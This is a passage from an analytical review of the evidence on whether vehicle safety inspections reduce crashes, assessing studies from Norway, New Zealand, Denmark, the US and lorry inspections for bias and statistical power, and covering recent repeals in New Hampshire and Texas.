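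This estimate supports enforcement but not the threshold, because it implies that every improvement in compliance helps, even well below 90%. If each percentage point had reduced smoking by 2% in Massachusetts, the 37-point gap between the two groups of communities would have cut daily smoking by about half, and the surveys would almost certainly have detected that. Habits may take longer than two years to change, because students who already smoke may keep smoking while fewer new ones start. If that isn't the explanation, either the national estimate is much too high or compliance has a weaker effect at lower levels.

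The threshold argument is also hard to disprove, because its supporters can attribute any failure to compliance that was still too low. A fair test would need several towns that kept compliance close to 100% for years, measured by testers whom shops could not tell from ordinary teenage customers. Even then, friends and parents could supply tobacco. A later trial with about 25,000 students studied laws that penalise minors for possessing, using or buying tobacco. Smoking rose more slowly in the experimental towns than in the control towns. These laws cover cigarettes from friends as well as shops, but they punish the teenagers whom the sales laws are meant to protect.

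## Crash records of individual cars before and after inspection

Most research on whether car inspections prevent crashes relies on records of when cars were inspected and which ones crashed. Martín-delosReyes and colleagues started with 5,065 references for their 2021 review, read 54 articles in full and kept six studies. They left out comparisons between whole states or countries, which they consider weak evidence about causes. In all six studies except Fosser's trial, owners or the law decided when a car was inspected, and the researchers only observed what happened.

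The review does not combine the six results into a single estimate, because the studies measured different things. Some compared inspected cars with uninspected ones, while others compared two inspection frequencies, or cars at different times since their last inspection. Some used official crash records, which miss many minor crashes, and others used insurers' records. The studies were also published over a period of 35 years, during which cars and inspection laws changed a great deal. The reduction of around 9% that the review calls realistic comes from two of the six studies.

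### The same cars before and after inspection

Christensen and Elvik (2007) combined one insurer's accident records with official inspection records for 253,098 Norwegian cars between 1998 and 2005. They compared each car's accident rate before and after inspection, which controls for a driver's lasting habits, provided the car doesn't change hands.

Accident rates did not fall after inspection, even though cars with technical defects had more accidents before inspection and inspection greatly reduced the number of defects. The rate was 2.6% higher after inspection among cars inspected once (interval −0.7% to 6.0%) and 8.4% higher among cars inspected twice (interval 3.9% to 13.2%). Chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase among cars inspected twice.

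If drivers became overconfident after inspection, as Christensen and Elvik suggested, accidents should have risen most among owners whose cars had obvious defects repaired, and least among those whose cars passed without any work. Drivers would also have to behave much less safely to cancel the benefit of the repairs and still produce a rise of 8.4%.

They also suggested that owners who care little about safety both neglect their cars and drive badly. This would explain why defects were associated with accidents and why repairing them made little difference. It is the more convincing explanation of the two, but it does not account for the rise in accidents.

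The rise may come from the method. Only cars that reached an inspection could be compared before and after it, so cars wrecked beforehand were left out. Suppose 1,000 cars are due for inspection, 50 of them crash in the year before, and one of those is wrecked. The remaining 999 cars had 49 crashes. If nothing about the cars or drivers changes, they will have about 50 in the following year, an apparent rise of 2%. If five cars had been wrecked, the apparent rise would be about 11%. Keall, Stephan and colleagues (2012) point out this bias in *Road safety benefits of vehicle roadworthiness inspections in New Zealand and Victoria*, but think it affects insurance data less, because most claims are for minor damage.

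Cars are also older after an inspection than before it. Keall and colleagues found that crash risk in New Zealand rose by 7.8% with each year of a car's age, partly because different people drive older cars and use them differently. A third of that increase would account for the whole 2.6% rise in a year. Christensen and Elvik's statistical models may have removed some of this trend, but Martín-delosReyes and colleagues gave the study no points for the comparability of its groups. The study is therefore weak evidence that inspection makes driving more dangerous, and it cannot rule out a small benefit hidden by these biases.

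### Time since the last inspection

If inspection prevents crashes by removing defects, a car should be safest just after its inspection and become more dangerous as new defects appear. *Does periodic vehicle inspection prevent accidents?* (White, 1986) tested this with 9,714 cars in the Levin area of New Zealand. Over the 26 weeks after an inspection, the accident rate rose by about 2.8% a week. White concluded that inspection has an immediate safety benefit, which then wears off.

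That rise is too steep for defects to explain. An increase of 2.8% a week doubles the accident rate in 26 weeks (e^(0.028 × 26) ≈ 2.1). If new defects caused the whole rise, they would cause about half of all accidents by the end of the period, but the highest published estimate of that share for a developed country is 19%. The reviewers note that White did not account for how much people drove, which may also have changed over the 26 weeks.

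White's second measure, the proportion of crashed cars with a preventable defect that might have contributed to the accident, also rose with time since inspection. But it would rise even if defects never caused an accident, because cars that crash for other reasons also accumulate defects between inspections. The increase in risk was no steeper in older cars, where defects should appear faster, although a study of one small area could easily have missed such a difference.

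Keall and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern in newer data from the same country. Among cars up to six years old with owners aged 30 to 59, crashes per kilometre began to fall about 140 days after inspection. The researchers had only the distance driven in the previous year, so a car that its owner had nearly stopped using would seem very safe, and they think this explains the especially low rates more than a year after inspection. The fall does not show that cars become safer as their inspections go out of date.

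Olesen and colleagues used a far larger sample of 72,089 cars that crashed in Denmark between 2009 and 2017. For each one, they randomly picked up to five other cars of the same age, make and weight class, and compared how long it had been since each car's last inspection. The Danish road traffic authority, which runs the inspection programme, paid for the study and commented on the report. The researchers followed the report with a journal article, *The effect of periodic vehicle inspection on road traffic crash risk* (2024).

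This method largely avoids the problem of careful owners. Danish cars are due every two years after their first inspection, and the study included only cars whose owners had kept to the schedule. Among these owners, a careless driver is as likely as a careful one to be near the start or the end of the two years. The study also adjusted for the total distance on the odometer, which mattered because cars with at least 247,000 kilometres had 81% higher odds of crashing than those with up to 85,000.

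The odds of crashing hardly varied with time since inspection. Compared with cars inspected in the previous 90 days, cars inspected three to six months earlier had 3% higher odds, and the odds were 2% higher in each later period. Overall, the differences were well within what chance would produce. The 3% figure came close to statistical significance, but Olesen and colleagues regard it as a chance finding. Crashes also showed no clear peak partway through the interval between inspections, where repairs made ahead of the next test should have produced one.

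These figures are consistent with either no effect or an effect as small as the simple model predicts. If defects contribute to 3% of crashes and inspection removes half of those defects, cars whose repairs have worn off should crash about 1.5% more often than newly inspected ones. The Danish estimate for the last six months before the next test was a crash rate 2% higher, with an interval from 1% lower to 5% higher. The width of that interval implies a smallest detectable effect of about 4%, similar to the Norwegian trial's. All four estimates were above zero, but this adds little evidence because each compares a later period with the same group of newly inspected cars. If that group had fewer crashes than usual by chance, all four estimates would be too high.

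### Missing number plates

Olesen and colleagues needed a car's number plate to find its inspection date, but the plate was unknown for 32% of the 202,247 vehicles in the crash data. Some of these vehicles were foreign. The researchers assumed that the others had played only a minor part in their crashes, and left them out.

Some crashed cars may therefore have ended up in the comparison group. This can hardly have affected the results, because the unidentified vehicles included only about 36,000 cars and Denmark had about 2.5 million. The greater concern is that the unidentified cars may have gone longer without inspection than the others. In the worst case, where none of them had been inspected in the previous six months, cars last inspected more than six months ago would have a 70% higher crash risk than recently inspected cars. Olesen and colleagues call this worst case unrealistic.

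A much smaller imbalance could still hide an effect of the size the researchers were looking for. Among the crashed cars they could identify, 72% had last been inspected more than six months earlier. If the share was 75% among the unidentified cars, the true difference in risk would be about 5 percentage points larger than the study found. There is no obvious reason why police would record fewer plates from cars with older inspections, but even minor gaps in the records matter when a study relies on differences of 2% or 3%.

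### What would happen without inspection

The Danish study cannot show what would happen if Denmark abolished inspection, because every car in it was subject to the inspection law, including those last tested almost two years earlier. Suppose that 50 in every 1,000 cars would crash each year without the law, but only 47 do with it, because owners maintain their brakes all year for fear of failing. The rate would be 47 both just after an inspection and just before the next one, so researchers comparing the two would find no difference and miss a 6% benefit. They would also find no difference if inspection did nothing and the rate were always 50.

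Long-lasting repairs would also hide a benefit of inspection. If an inspection leads an owner to replace a corroded brake pipe, the new pipe may last until the car is scrapped, so the risk does not rise again before the next test. Cars scrapped because they would fail the test drop out of the comparison. Olesen and colleagues see no evidence for inspecting cars more often, but acknowledge that their study cannot show whether longer intervals would lead to more crashes.

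The study also excluded cars whose owners had not kept to the schedule. Wenande (2017), in *Record number of vehicle owners dodging inspections in Denmark*, reports that 18,490 owners missed a mandatory inspection in 2016, three times as many as in 2013. A large inspection firm told the newspaper that some people drive their cars until they fall apart. The missed inspections equal only about 1.4% of the 1.28 million car and van inspections Denmark carries out each year, but they may involve many of the most dangerous cars.

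Data from the Australian state of Victoria come closer to showing what happens without periodic inspection. Cars there normally need a roadworthiness certificate only when they are sold or re-registered, so an owner who keeps a car may go years without another inspection. Keall and colleagues followed about 5 million periods of ownership from 2000 to 2009. Among cars bought when they were five to ten years old, 0.87% had crashed within one year and 1.81% within two. If the second year had been as safe as the first, the two-year figure would have been 1.74%, about 4% lower.

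This is the source of the 4% estimate for Victoria given earlier. The estimate is an upper limit because it counts the whole increase in the second year as an effect of deterioration, although new owners may also use their cars differently at first. After two or three years, crash risk levelled off for several years, even though the cars kept ageing. Deterioration therefore seems unlikely to cause many crashes, unless people drove much less as their cars aged.

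### Inspected and uninspected cars in Alabama and Auckland

Schroer and Peyton found 9.1% fewer crashes among inspected cars than uninspected ones in Alabama, where inspection was voluntary. The main problem with this comparison is that the owners of the two groups of cars may be very different. Schroer and Peyton also used a one-tailed test, which can detect a difference only in the expected direction and accepts weaker evidence for it than the usual two-tailed test.

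According to Olesen and colleagues, Schroer and Peyton also found that the crash rate of participating cars was 5% lower just after inspection. This result is hard to explain by careful owners being more likely to take part, because all of these owners had chosen to take part. But they could also choose when to have the car inspected, and a driver who has just had a crash may be more likely to do so. Crashes would then tend to come shortly before an inspection even if inspection prevented none.

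*Does periodic vehicle inspection reduce car crash injury?* (Blows, Ivers and colleagues, 2003) reported a much larger difference in New Zealand. Cars without a valid certificate had 3.08 times the odds of a crash that killed an occupant or put one in hospital. The 2.67 given earlier comes from the same study, and the reviewers explain that the estimate depends on how the researchers treated missing answers. If lacking a certificate tripled the risk, it would cause about two-thirds of the serious crashes among cars without one, a share that defects could hardly explain.

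The same study gives another reason to suspect confounding. Cars whose tyre pressure had not been checked in the past three months had 1.89 times the odds of a serious crash. Underinflated tyres may cause some crashes, but people who check their tyres probably also drive more carefully. The estimate was also not very stable, since Blows and colleagues reported an odds ratio of 4.10 in a 2002 conference version of the study with the same number of drivers.

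Blows and colleagues adjusted the inspection result for drivers' age, sex, ethnicity, licence type and marijuana use, but not for speed or seat-belt use, which they included in the adjustments for tyre pressure. In a published reply, Hockey (2003) objected that the attitudes that lead people to ignore inspections may also lead them to drive dangerously. *Prevalence of and Factors Associated with Driving a Vehicle with Timed-Out Inspection*, a Spanish study, supports this objection by linking expired certificates to licence offences, as well as to older and defective vehicles. Olesen and colleagues add that injured drivers may have been more willing to admit that they had no certificate.

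Blows and colleagues nevertheless recommended keeping inspection programmes and supported introducing them elsewhere. Their study is good evidence that drivers without a certificate are a high-risk group, which could help police decide which cars to stop. However, it does not provide good evidence that making those drivers get a certificate would prevent most of their crashes.

### Inspection every six months in New Zealand

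Keall and Newstead (2013) used a comparison in which owners had less choice. At the time, New Zealand cars needed an inspection every year until they were six years old and every six months after that. If more frequent inspection prevents crashes, crash risk should drop, or at least rise less than usual, when cars move to the six-monthly schedule.

In a 2012 report, Keall and colleagues used 2.7 million vehicle-years of data (a vehicle-year is one car for one year) to estimate how crash risk normally rises with a car's age. They then estimated that the risk for cars aged seven or more was 8% below that trend, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4% to 15%.

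Martín-delosReyes and colleagues describe this result as statistically significant, whereas Olesen and colleagues say it was not. Martín-delosReyes and colleagues are right, because the interval narrowly excludes zero. It corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04, meaning that if the extra inspections did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time.

The true effect is probably much smaller than 8%. The study could reliably detect only falls of about 11% or more, so its estimate may well be exaggerated, like the one from Californian workplaces. Inspectors found only 13.5% fewer faults per inspection after the change. If defects contribute to 3% of crashes, removing 13.5% of them would prevent about 0.4% of crashes, which is at the bottom of the interval. Keall and colleagues calculate that, for crashes to fall by 8%, repairing a single fault would have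 to reduce a faulty car's crash risk by about 60%. They consider this unrealistic and favour the lower values in the interval.

The fall in faults is surprisingly small. If inspections and repairs removed every fault, and new faults appeared steadily, inspecting cars twice as often should nearly halve the number found each time. Keall and colleagues could find no systematic checks of how many faults New Zealand inspectors miss or how good garages' repairs are. Better inspections might therefore prevent more crashes than more frequent ones.

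Even an 8% fall would not have justified the cost of six-monthly inspections. Keall and colleagues estimated that each inspection cost an owner about NZ$126, including the fee, travel, time and the chance of a return visit after failing. The six-monthly schedule required almost 2 million extra inspections a year, costing about $250 million. Cars aged 7 to 20 were involved in 7,396 injury crashes in 2010, which cost society about $324,000 each, or $2.4 billion in total. Preventing 8% of these would save about $190 million. Injury crashes would have to fall by slightly more than 10% to cover the cost of the extra inspections, if any benefit from fewer minor crashes or cleaner exhausts is ignored.

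The researchers estimated that the inspection scheme as a whole would have to reduce injury crashes by 12% to break even. Monash University's *Mandatory vehicle inspections*, a summary for the public, mistakenly applies this figure to the six-monthly inspections alone. Keall and colleagues doubted that mechanical defects cause even 12% of crashes, but they acknowledged that defects may matter more in severe crashes, which would make inspection worth more than a simple count of crashes suggests.

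In 2014, New Zealand moved many cars from six-monthly to yearly inspection. RNZ's *Increase in unwarranted vehicles involved in serious crashes 'concerning'* reports that the country's transport agency saw no evidence linking this change to a later rise in serious crashes. This is weaker evidence than a study designed to look for such a link would provide. The government has since considered making inspections even less frequent. The Ministry of Transport's *Cost benefit analysis of changes to vehicle inspection* estimates that two proposals to do so would both bring net benefits, mainly because owners would spend less time and money on inspections.

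## States and countries with and without car inspection

The Danish study could not detect deterrence, because every car in it was subject to the same inspection law. Comparing places with and without inspection can detect it across the whole fleet, because owners prepare for a test only where one is required. The comparison also includes any effect of inspection on how soon owners scrap old cars or how carefully they drive.

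Comparing states introduces more confounding, because states that inspect cars also differ from other states in their roads, incomes, weather and policing, and any of these can affect road deaths more than inspection does. Merrell, Poitras and Sutter (1999), in *The effectiveness of vehicle safety inspections*, used data on the 50 American states from 1981 to 1993. When they compared states with each other, inspection seemed to reduce deaths significantly. The benefit disappeared once they used fixed effects, a method that measures each state's death rate against that state's own norm. They found no significant effect on injuries either.

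With fixed effects, only states that changed their law provide direct evidence about inspection. Merrell and colleagues had 20 such changes in 15 states. The United States suits this research because its states can choose whether to inspect cars, while European Union law requires every member to do so.

### A synthetic New Jersey

New Jersey ended safety inspections of cars in August 2010. To estimate what would have happened otherwise, Hoagland and Woolley (2018), in *It's No Accident*, used a synthetic control, which here is a weighted average of other states that resembles New Jersey. All of those states required inspection throughout 2000 to 2015. They used data from a federal database of fatal accidents and assigned each accident to the states where the vehicles were registered, because a New Jersey car with bad brakes may crash in Pennsylvania.

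A computer program chose the states' weights in two steps. It first weighted characteristics of the states, such as earlier death rates and the share of accidents in urban areas, by how well they predicted deaths before the repeal. It then looked for the mix of states closest to New Jersey on those characteristics. No state can have a negative weight and the states' weights must add up to 1, so the synthetic state always falls within the range of the real ones.

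For yearly deaths in accidents involving car failure, the mix of states compared with New Jersey was 41.4% Massachusetts, 32.0% Virginia, 26.1% Rhode Island and 0.5% Louisiana. If the death rate in one year were 0.2 per 100,000 people in Massachusetts and Rhode Island and 0.3 in Virginia, the synthetic rate would be about 0.23 (0.414 × 0.2 + 0.320 × 0.3 + 0.261 × 0.2, with Louisiana adding almost nothing). If New Jersey's rate matched the synthetic rate before 2010 and rose above it afterwards, the end of inspection would be a likely cause.

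Before the repeal, synthetic New Jersey matched the real state well on total road deaths, with a correlation of 0.93. The match was weaker for deaths involving car failure, at 0.78, though Pennsylvania alone would have been much worse, at −0.39. With monthly figures, the correlation for these deaths was only 0.21, because New Jersey has so few of them in a month. The mix of states in synthetic New Jersey was also unstable, as New York had no weight in the yearly model of car-failure deaths but 53% in the monthly one.

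Hoagland and Woolley found no significant rise in deaths from car failure, or in the share of accidents involving car failure, after New Jersey ended inspection. Compared with the synthetic state, New Jersey did slightly better after the repeal than before it on both car-failure deaths and all deaths.

The size of the rise that the study could have missed can be estimated from how much the gap between the two New Jerseys varied. For car-failure deaths, the gap had a standard deviation of 0.04 over the ten years before the repeal and 0.06 over the six years from 2010. These figures appear to be deaths per 100,000 people. The typical error in the change is then

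√(0.04²/10 + 0.06²/6) ≈ 0.028

and the smallest detectable effect is 2.8 times that, or about 0.08. New Jersey had about 8 road deaths per 100,000 people a year. If car failure contributed to 3% of them, as in the country as a whole, its rate was about 0.25, so the study could have missed a rise of up to about 30%. For all road deaths, the same calculation gives about 6%.

In the earlier worked example, inspection prevented 30% of defect-related crashes, so ending it would raise their number by 43% (for example, from 70 to 100). A rise that large would probably have been visible in New Jersey's data, but there was none. This is evidence that inspection there removed fewer dangerous defects than in the example. The calculation is only approximate because it relies on each year being independent and the synthetic state being a fair comparison.

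Hoagland and Woolley also ran placebo tests, in which they pretended that each of the 16 other states had ended inspection in 2010. New Jersey's gap was well within the range of the other states' gaps. But New Jersey would have the largest of the 17 gaps by chance about 6% of the time, so this test could not have met the usual 5% standard even if deaths had risen sharply. When they left out the three neighbouring states and the three with the largest weights, the synthetic New Jersey's typical error before the repeal grew almost fivefold. A good synthetic New Jersey therefore depends on a handful of states in the same region.

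A simpler comparison with Pennsylvania, Delaware and New York suggested that ending inspection had significantly reduced car-failure deaths. Hoagland and Woolley attribute this result to a poor choice of comparison group, because it disappeared when they used a slightly smaller or larger group.

New Jersey kept its exhaust tests and dropped only the safety checks, to save about $12 million a year, according to Claims Journal's *No Rise in New Jersey Crashes Despite End of DMV Safety Inspections* (2014). Police could still fine drivers for bald tyres. The same article reports a newspaper's finding that vehicle malfunctions accounted for about 2% of the state's accidents both before and after the change. That agrees with the synthetic control, but rounding could hide a large change, such as a 50% increase from 1.6% to 2.4%.

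### Fifty states over 44 years

In *The Impact of Periodic Passenger Vehicle Safety Inspection Programs on Roadway Fatalities*, Acharya, AitBihiOuali and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion. They used the same federal database, but for all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1975 to 2018. They kept only accidents in which every vehicle was a passenger vehicle registered in the state where it crashed, which left about 1.33 million fatal accidents.

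The first model estimates that states with inspection had 2.8% fewer deaths per registered vehicle, with a 90% confidence interval from 0% to 5.6%. The more usual 95% interval would run from about 0.5% more deaths to 6.1% fewer, so the result is not quite statistically significant. A second model, which starts in 1980 and omits some years, adjusts for more variables, including the size of each state's economy and the party in power. It estimates a 5.5% reduction, with a 95% interval from 0.4% to 10.6%.

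Acharya and colleagues led with an estimate of 2.8% in a January 2022 manuscript and with 5.5% in the published abstract. They report both figures, and they may have had good reasons for preferring the model with more controls. But one reasonable model gives an estimate about twice as large as the other, which suggests that the uncertainty is greater than either interval implies.

Both models use fixed effects for states and for years, which remove lasting differences between states and changes that affect the whole country. Their estimates still depend on the assumption that, after adjustment for the other variables, deaths in the states that ended inspection would otherwise have followed the same trend as in the other states. Seat-belt laws are one reason to doubt this. States adopted them at different times, so the fixed effects don't remove their influence, and neither model includes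 them as a variable. If states that kept inspection also tended to adopt strict seat-belt or drink-driving laws early, the estimated benefit of inspection would include some of the lives those laws saved.

The longer model has 2,244 observations, one for each state in each year, but they are also less informative than they look because most are from states whose law was the same as the year before. States later abolished 18 of the 32 programmes running in 1976, so the study mainly compares those 18 states with the others, before and after repeal.

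Acharya and colleagues claim to show that inspection causes the fall in deaths. They use instrumental variables, a method that considers only the variation in inspection predicted by an outside factor. That factor must affect deaths only through inspection. They chose two factors, the shares of fatal accidents three years earlier that involved speeding and drink-driving. But a state with many drunk drivers probably still has many three years later, and Acharya and colleagues also say that states react to such accidents with more policing and lower speed limits. Both factors can therefore affect deaths in ways unrelated to inspection. The paper also reports that a Sargan test rejected its null hypothesis, which normally means that at least one of the factors is unsuitable.

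The estimate from this method is also implausible. It implies that inspection reduces deaths by about a third, well above the highest estimate of the defect share in a developed country, 19%. Acharya and colleagues take this as a sign that their main models understate the benefit, but it is more likely that the method failed.

A less prominent but more informative result in the paper is that police recorded a vehicle defect in about 3% of fatal accidents, and that this share was 0.7 percentage points lower in states that required inspection. That would be a fall of about 0.7% in all fatal accidents, close to the 0.9% in the worked example. The investigator Edwards and Hemans consulted expected police to record only about half of the dangerous defects, in which case the true fall might be 1.4%. Acharya and colleagues give this result little weight because the model explains little of the variation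 between states, but such a model can still estimate a single effect well. However, police in inspection states may be slower to suspect a defect in a car with a valid sticker, which would make inspection look more effective than it is.

The inspection industry paid for part of this research. Some of the funding came through a transport research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that receives money from CITA, the international association of inspection bodies. CITA's *The benefits of safety inspection in the US* says that CITA partially supported the study, and it quotes the lower figure of 2.8%. CITA has an obvious interest in the result, but this doesn't make the estimates wrong, and other researchers can check them because the data are public.

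### Whether the two results conflict

If inspection reduces deaths by 2.8%, ending it should raise them by about 2.9%. The New Jersey figures for all road deaths imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 6% to a rise of about 4%. A rise of 2.9% is inside that range, so the two studies can both be right. The higher estimate, a 5.5% reduction, would imply a rise of 5.8% and fits the New Jersey figures less well, but its confidence interval includes reductions as small as 0.4%.

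The studies also measured different things. Hoagland and Woolley focused on accidents in which police had recorded a car failure, while Acharya and colleagues counted all deaths. If worn tyres turn a skid on a wet road into a fatal crash and the police record only the rain, the death would count in the second study but not as a car failure in the first. New Jersey also kept its exhaust tests, and its repeal came late, when cars were more reliable than they had been for most of the 44 years.

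The two papers differ more in their recommendations than in their evidence. Hoagland and Woolley conclude that states should spend the money on other safety measures, such as enforcing seat-belt laws. They cite an analysis in which Pennsylvania motorists spend $260 million to $600 million for every 11 million vehicles inspected. Pennsylvania had 1,190 road deaths in 2018. If inspection prevents 2.8% of deaths, it saves about 34 lives a year at roughly $8 million to $18 million each, and if it prevents only 0.9%, it saves about 11 at $24 million to $56 million each. American regulators generally value a life saved at somewhat over $10 million, so inspection could be worth its cost at 2.8% but not at 0.9%. This comparison leaves out the value of preventing injuries and the cost of repairs. Neither study is precise enough to distinguish between the two effects.

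### Older studies and older cars

Earlier American studies disagreed even more. Loeb and Gilad (1984) estimated that inspection in New Jersey prevented over 300 deaths a year, a 20% reduction. They used records from 1929 to 1979, which Fosser thought was too long a period for such a comparison. Garbacz (1990) took a later version of their model and added a measure of what an accident costs the driver, and the estimated benefit disappeared.

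Researchers who compared states at one point in time disagreed too. Merrell and colleagues list two studies by Loeb that found inspection effective and one by Crain that did not. Among researchers who combined data from several states and years, Leigh found no benefit, while Saffer and Grossman found fewer deaths among young drivers.

Poitras and Sutter (2002) asked whether inspection improves maintenance. In data from 1953 to 1967, states with inspection had no fewer old cars on the road than states without it, and their repair garages earned no more. If inspection had forced owners to repair or scrap many bad cars, at least one of these figures should have changed. Acharya and colleagues object that most of the programmes were still new, so the data may not capture their long-term effects.

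Using county data, Keeler (1994) found that inspection reduced deaths in 1970 but not in 1980. Hoagland and Woolley think this was probably because newer cars were safer. That is plausible, and it would also explain why studies of early data tended to be more favourable to inspection than studies of later data.

But the early studies also did the least to control for differences between states, so better methods in later studies may explain the trend just as well. Keeler's result for 1970 comes from comparing counties with each other, and that kind of comparison gave misleading results in Merrell and colleagues' data. The estimates from Acharya and colleagues don't fit the theory. Their second model gives the larger benefit even though it leaves out the late 1970s, when inspection should have worked better. But that model also has more control variables, so the difference between the two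 estimates is weak evidence about change over time. A proper test would use the same model to estimate the effect separately for each decade.

### Changes to the law since 2025

American states have continued to drop inspection. In January 2025 Texas stopped requiring safety inspections for most private cars, though some urban counties still require exhaust tests. Fourteen states still require inspection every year, according to *Changes to the state's vehicle inspection system create a compromise for Vermonters* (Bertrand, 2026).

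Vermont is one of them, but it has made its test easier to pass. Under a law in force since July 2026, inspectors fail a car only if a defect makes it an immediate safety risk. They tell the owner about any other defects but pass the car. A new inspection manual, in effect since August, relaxes the rules on rust, brakes and chipped windscreens and no longer covers headlamp aim. Vermont's failure rate will probably fall as a result, even if its cars get no safer. If the old test mostly caught defects that seldom cause crashes, deaths will hardly change, and owners will save money.

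New Hampshire has stopped inspecting cars, but its repeal of the inspection requirement is still in legal dispute. Governor Kelly Ayotte signed the repeal in June 2025 as part of the state budget, and it was due to take effect on 31 January 2026. Gordon-Darby, the company that ran the state's exhaust tests, sued, arguing that New Hampshire needed permission from the Environmental Protection Agency under the Clean Air Act. A federal judge issued a preliminary injunction against the repeal days before it was due to take effect, as CBS News reported in *Elimination of mandatory car inspections in New Hampshire on hold* (2026). The state stopped enforcing inspection anyway. The injunction exposed it to daily fines, but by late March no court had ordered it to pay any, according to NEPM's *Feds say they will fast-track decision on NH car inspection repeal* (2026).

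In August the EPA proposed to approve the change, according to NHPR's *EPA takes initial steps to approve end of NH vehicle inspection program* (2026). At the start of October it had not made a final decision but was aiming for one by the end of the year. Gordon-Darby has withdrawn its lawsuit, but its lawyers are supporting another lawsuit by a resident with asthma, according to the New Hampshire Bulletin's *NH Republicans celebrate end of vehicle inspections as EPA head visits*. The dispute is about ozone, so crash safety is unlikely to decide whether inspection returns.

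In April 2025 the European Commission proposed yearly tests for cars and vans more than ten years old, which member states may currently test every two years. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the proposal before it becomes law.

### What New Hampshire could show

The evidence from New Hampshire so far is mostly inspection counts and anecdotes. In the Valley News article *Mechanics raise road safety concerns after NH car inspection pause* (2026), one garage owner says customers now put off replacing brake pads until the pads are worn down to nothing. Another says his garage used to do about 70 inspections a month at $49 each. Mechanics are well placed to notice neglected cars, but they also lose money when inspection ends, and they see only the cars that people bring in.

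Supporters of the repeal point to other states that have ended inspection. Steven Smith, the deputy speaker of the New Hampshire House, told a television station that "everybody didn't die" in those states. This is weak evidence that ending inspection is safe, because chance variation can hide a small rise in deaths. New Hampshire had 147 road deaths in 2018, so a rise of 2.9% would mean about four more a year, while chance alone typically moves the yearly total by about 12.

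Waiting longer will not help much. Suppose researchers compare the ten years before the repeal with the five years after it, and deaths stay near 147 a year. They would expect 1,470 deaths in the first period and 735 in the second, and the smallest rise they could reliably detect would be

2.8 × √(1/1,470 + 1/735) ≈ 13%

This is more than twice the rise implied by Acharya and colleagues' higher estimate. Counting minor crashes too would help, as long as people kept reporting them as before.

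Texas is much more promising. It had 3,642 road deaths in 2018. At that rate, comparing the five years before and after its repeal could distinguish a rise of about 3% from chance variation. Other changes in Texas over those ten years could easily affect deaths by more than that, so researchers would still need a good comparison group. A synthetic control for Texas may be hard to build from the states that still inspect cars, most of which are much smaller.

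New Hampshire has one advantage over New Jersey as a test case because it ended exhaust tests along with safety checks. No garage there can now offer an exhaust test, so owners no longer have to take their cars in at all, though some garages still do voluntary safety inspections. However, the repeal's effects have no clear start date. CBS News reported that inspections in November 2025, two months before the repeal was due, were already 33% below the previous year. Other owners had their cars inspected shortly before enforcement stopped, and any repairs they made may last into 2027. Vermont's new pass criteria make it a poor comparison for New Hampshire from the summer of 2026, though it would normally be an obvious one.

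Researchers could learn sooner whether New Hampshire's cars are getting worse by stopping cars at random there and in Massachusetts, which still inspects them, and measuring their tyres and brakes at the roadside. If 10% of cars in Massachusetts and 13% in New Hampshire had an illegal tyre, checking about 1,800 cars in each state would be enough to detect the difference. New Hampshire's tyres may already have been worse before the repeal, so researchers would need to repeat the survey to see whether the gap was growing. If it did not grow, a later rise in deaths would probably have some other cause.

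## Observational studies of lorries, exhaust tests, workplaces and restaurants

Inspecting lorries should do more good than inspecting cars, because lorries travel much further each year and do more damage in a crash, and roadside inspectors can check the driver's hours and sobriety as well as the brakes. But the evidence conflicts. Norwegian lorries had fewer accidents when officials inspected more of them, while American lorries had more accidents just after an inspection.

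### More inspections and fewer accidents in Norway

Rune Elvik works at the institute where Fosser ran the car trial. In *The effect on accidents of technical inspections of heavy vehicles in Norway* (2002), he compared the number of inspections with the number of lorries and buses in injury accidents, allowing for the general trend, economic growth and the number of new drivers. He estimated that abolishing inspections might raise accidents by 5–10% and that doubling them might reduce accidents by about as much. He called these results "not statistically significant and highly uncertain".

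Elvik's follow-up, *Effects on accidents of technical inspections of heavy goods vehicles in Norway* (2022), re-analyses the old data, from 1985 to 1997, and adds data from 2008 to 2020. In the later period, 20% more inspections were associated with 4–6% fewer accidents, and 20% fewer inspections with 5–8% more accidents. Elvik fitted a logarithmic curve, on which every 20% increase in inspections has about the same effect. Doubling the number of inspections takes almost four such increases, so if the curve holds that far, doubling would prevent roughly 15–23% of accidents, more than twice the 2002 estimate.

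Chance could easily produce a relationship like this. Elvik, Nævestad and colleagues (2022), in *Factors contributing to the decline in the number of heavy goods vehicles*, fitted a trend line in which the number of lorries in injury accidents fell from about 730 in 2007 to 258 in 2020. With numbers this small, chance typically shifts the year-to-year change by 5% to 9%, as much as the estimated effect of a 20% change in inspections. There are only about a dozen yearly changes to compare.

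Lorry accidents were also falling fast for other reasons. Elvik and colleagues examined 12 possible causes, including better roads and lower speeds, and could explain at most 37.5% of the decline. They estimate that technical inspections prevented 18.5 accidents in 2020 and electronic stability control prevented 49.7, but warn that their method cannot establish causes. The estimate for inspections also comes from Elvik's own curve, so it does not independently support that curve.

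Norwegian police also checked more lorry drivers in the later years, and *Effects on accidents of police checks of drivers of heavy goods vehicles* (2022) reports fewer accidents when checks increased. If technical inspections and police checks increased together, both estimates may include some of the same prevented accidents.

### American lorries after a weigh-station inspection

Liang used lorries' identification numbers to link American inspection records from 1996 to 2018 to police crash reports. In the 2023 version of the paper, Liang compared accident rates in the two weeks before and the two weeks after an inspection at a motorway weigh station. The rate averaged 6.37 accidents a day per 100,000 lorries over the four weeks, and was 2.84 higher after the inspection than before it, a difference equal to 44.6% of that average.

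Nearly all lorries must enter an open weigh station, but inspectors examine only some of them. They tend to skip lorries that have recently passed an inspection, and a lorry with no serious violations can get a sticker that exempts it for three months. The chance of another inspection is therefore only 1.3% in the following week and 8.9% in the following quarter. Liang's explanation is that drivers know this and become less careful.

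The kinds of accident that increased most seem to support this. Accidents involving only the lorry rose by 74.9%, while collisions with other moving vehicles, which may be the other driver's fault, rose by 28.6%. In Texas, crashes that police attributed to the lorry driver rose by about three-quarters, but other crashes did not rise significantly.

However, part of the rise may come from the same bias as in the Norwegian study that followed cars before and after inspection. A lorry that overturns will not reach a weigh station a few days later, so its crash is never counted as happening before an inspection, while a crash a few days after an inspection is counted.

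Liang tried to rule this out by looking only at crashes without injuries, which rose by 45.6%. But the federal crash files include these crashes only if a vehicle had to be towed away, so many of these lorries would have been off the road too. In another test, Liang replaced the inspection dates with random ones and found no rise. This test would not detect the problem either, because random dates, unlike real inspections, can fall while a lorry is being repaired.

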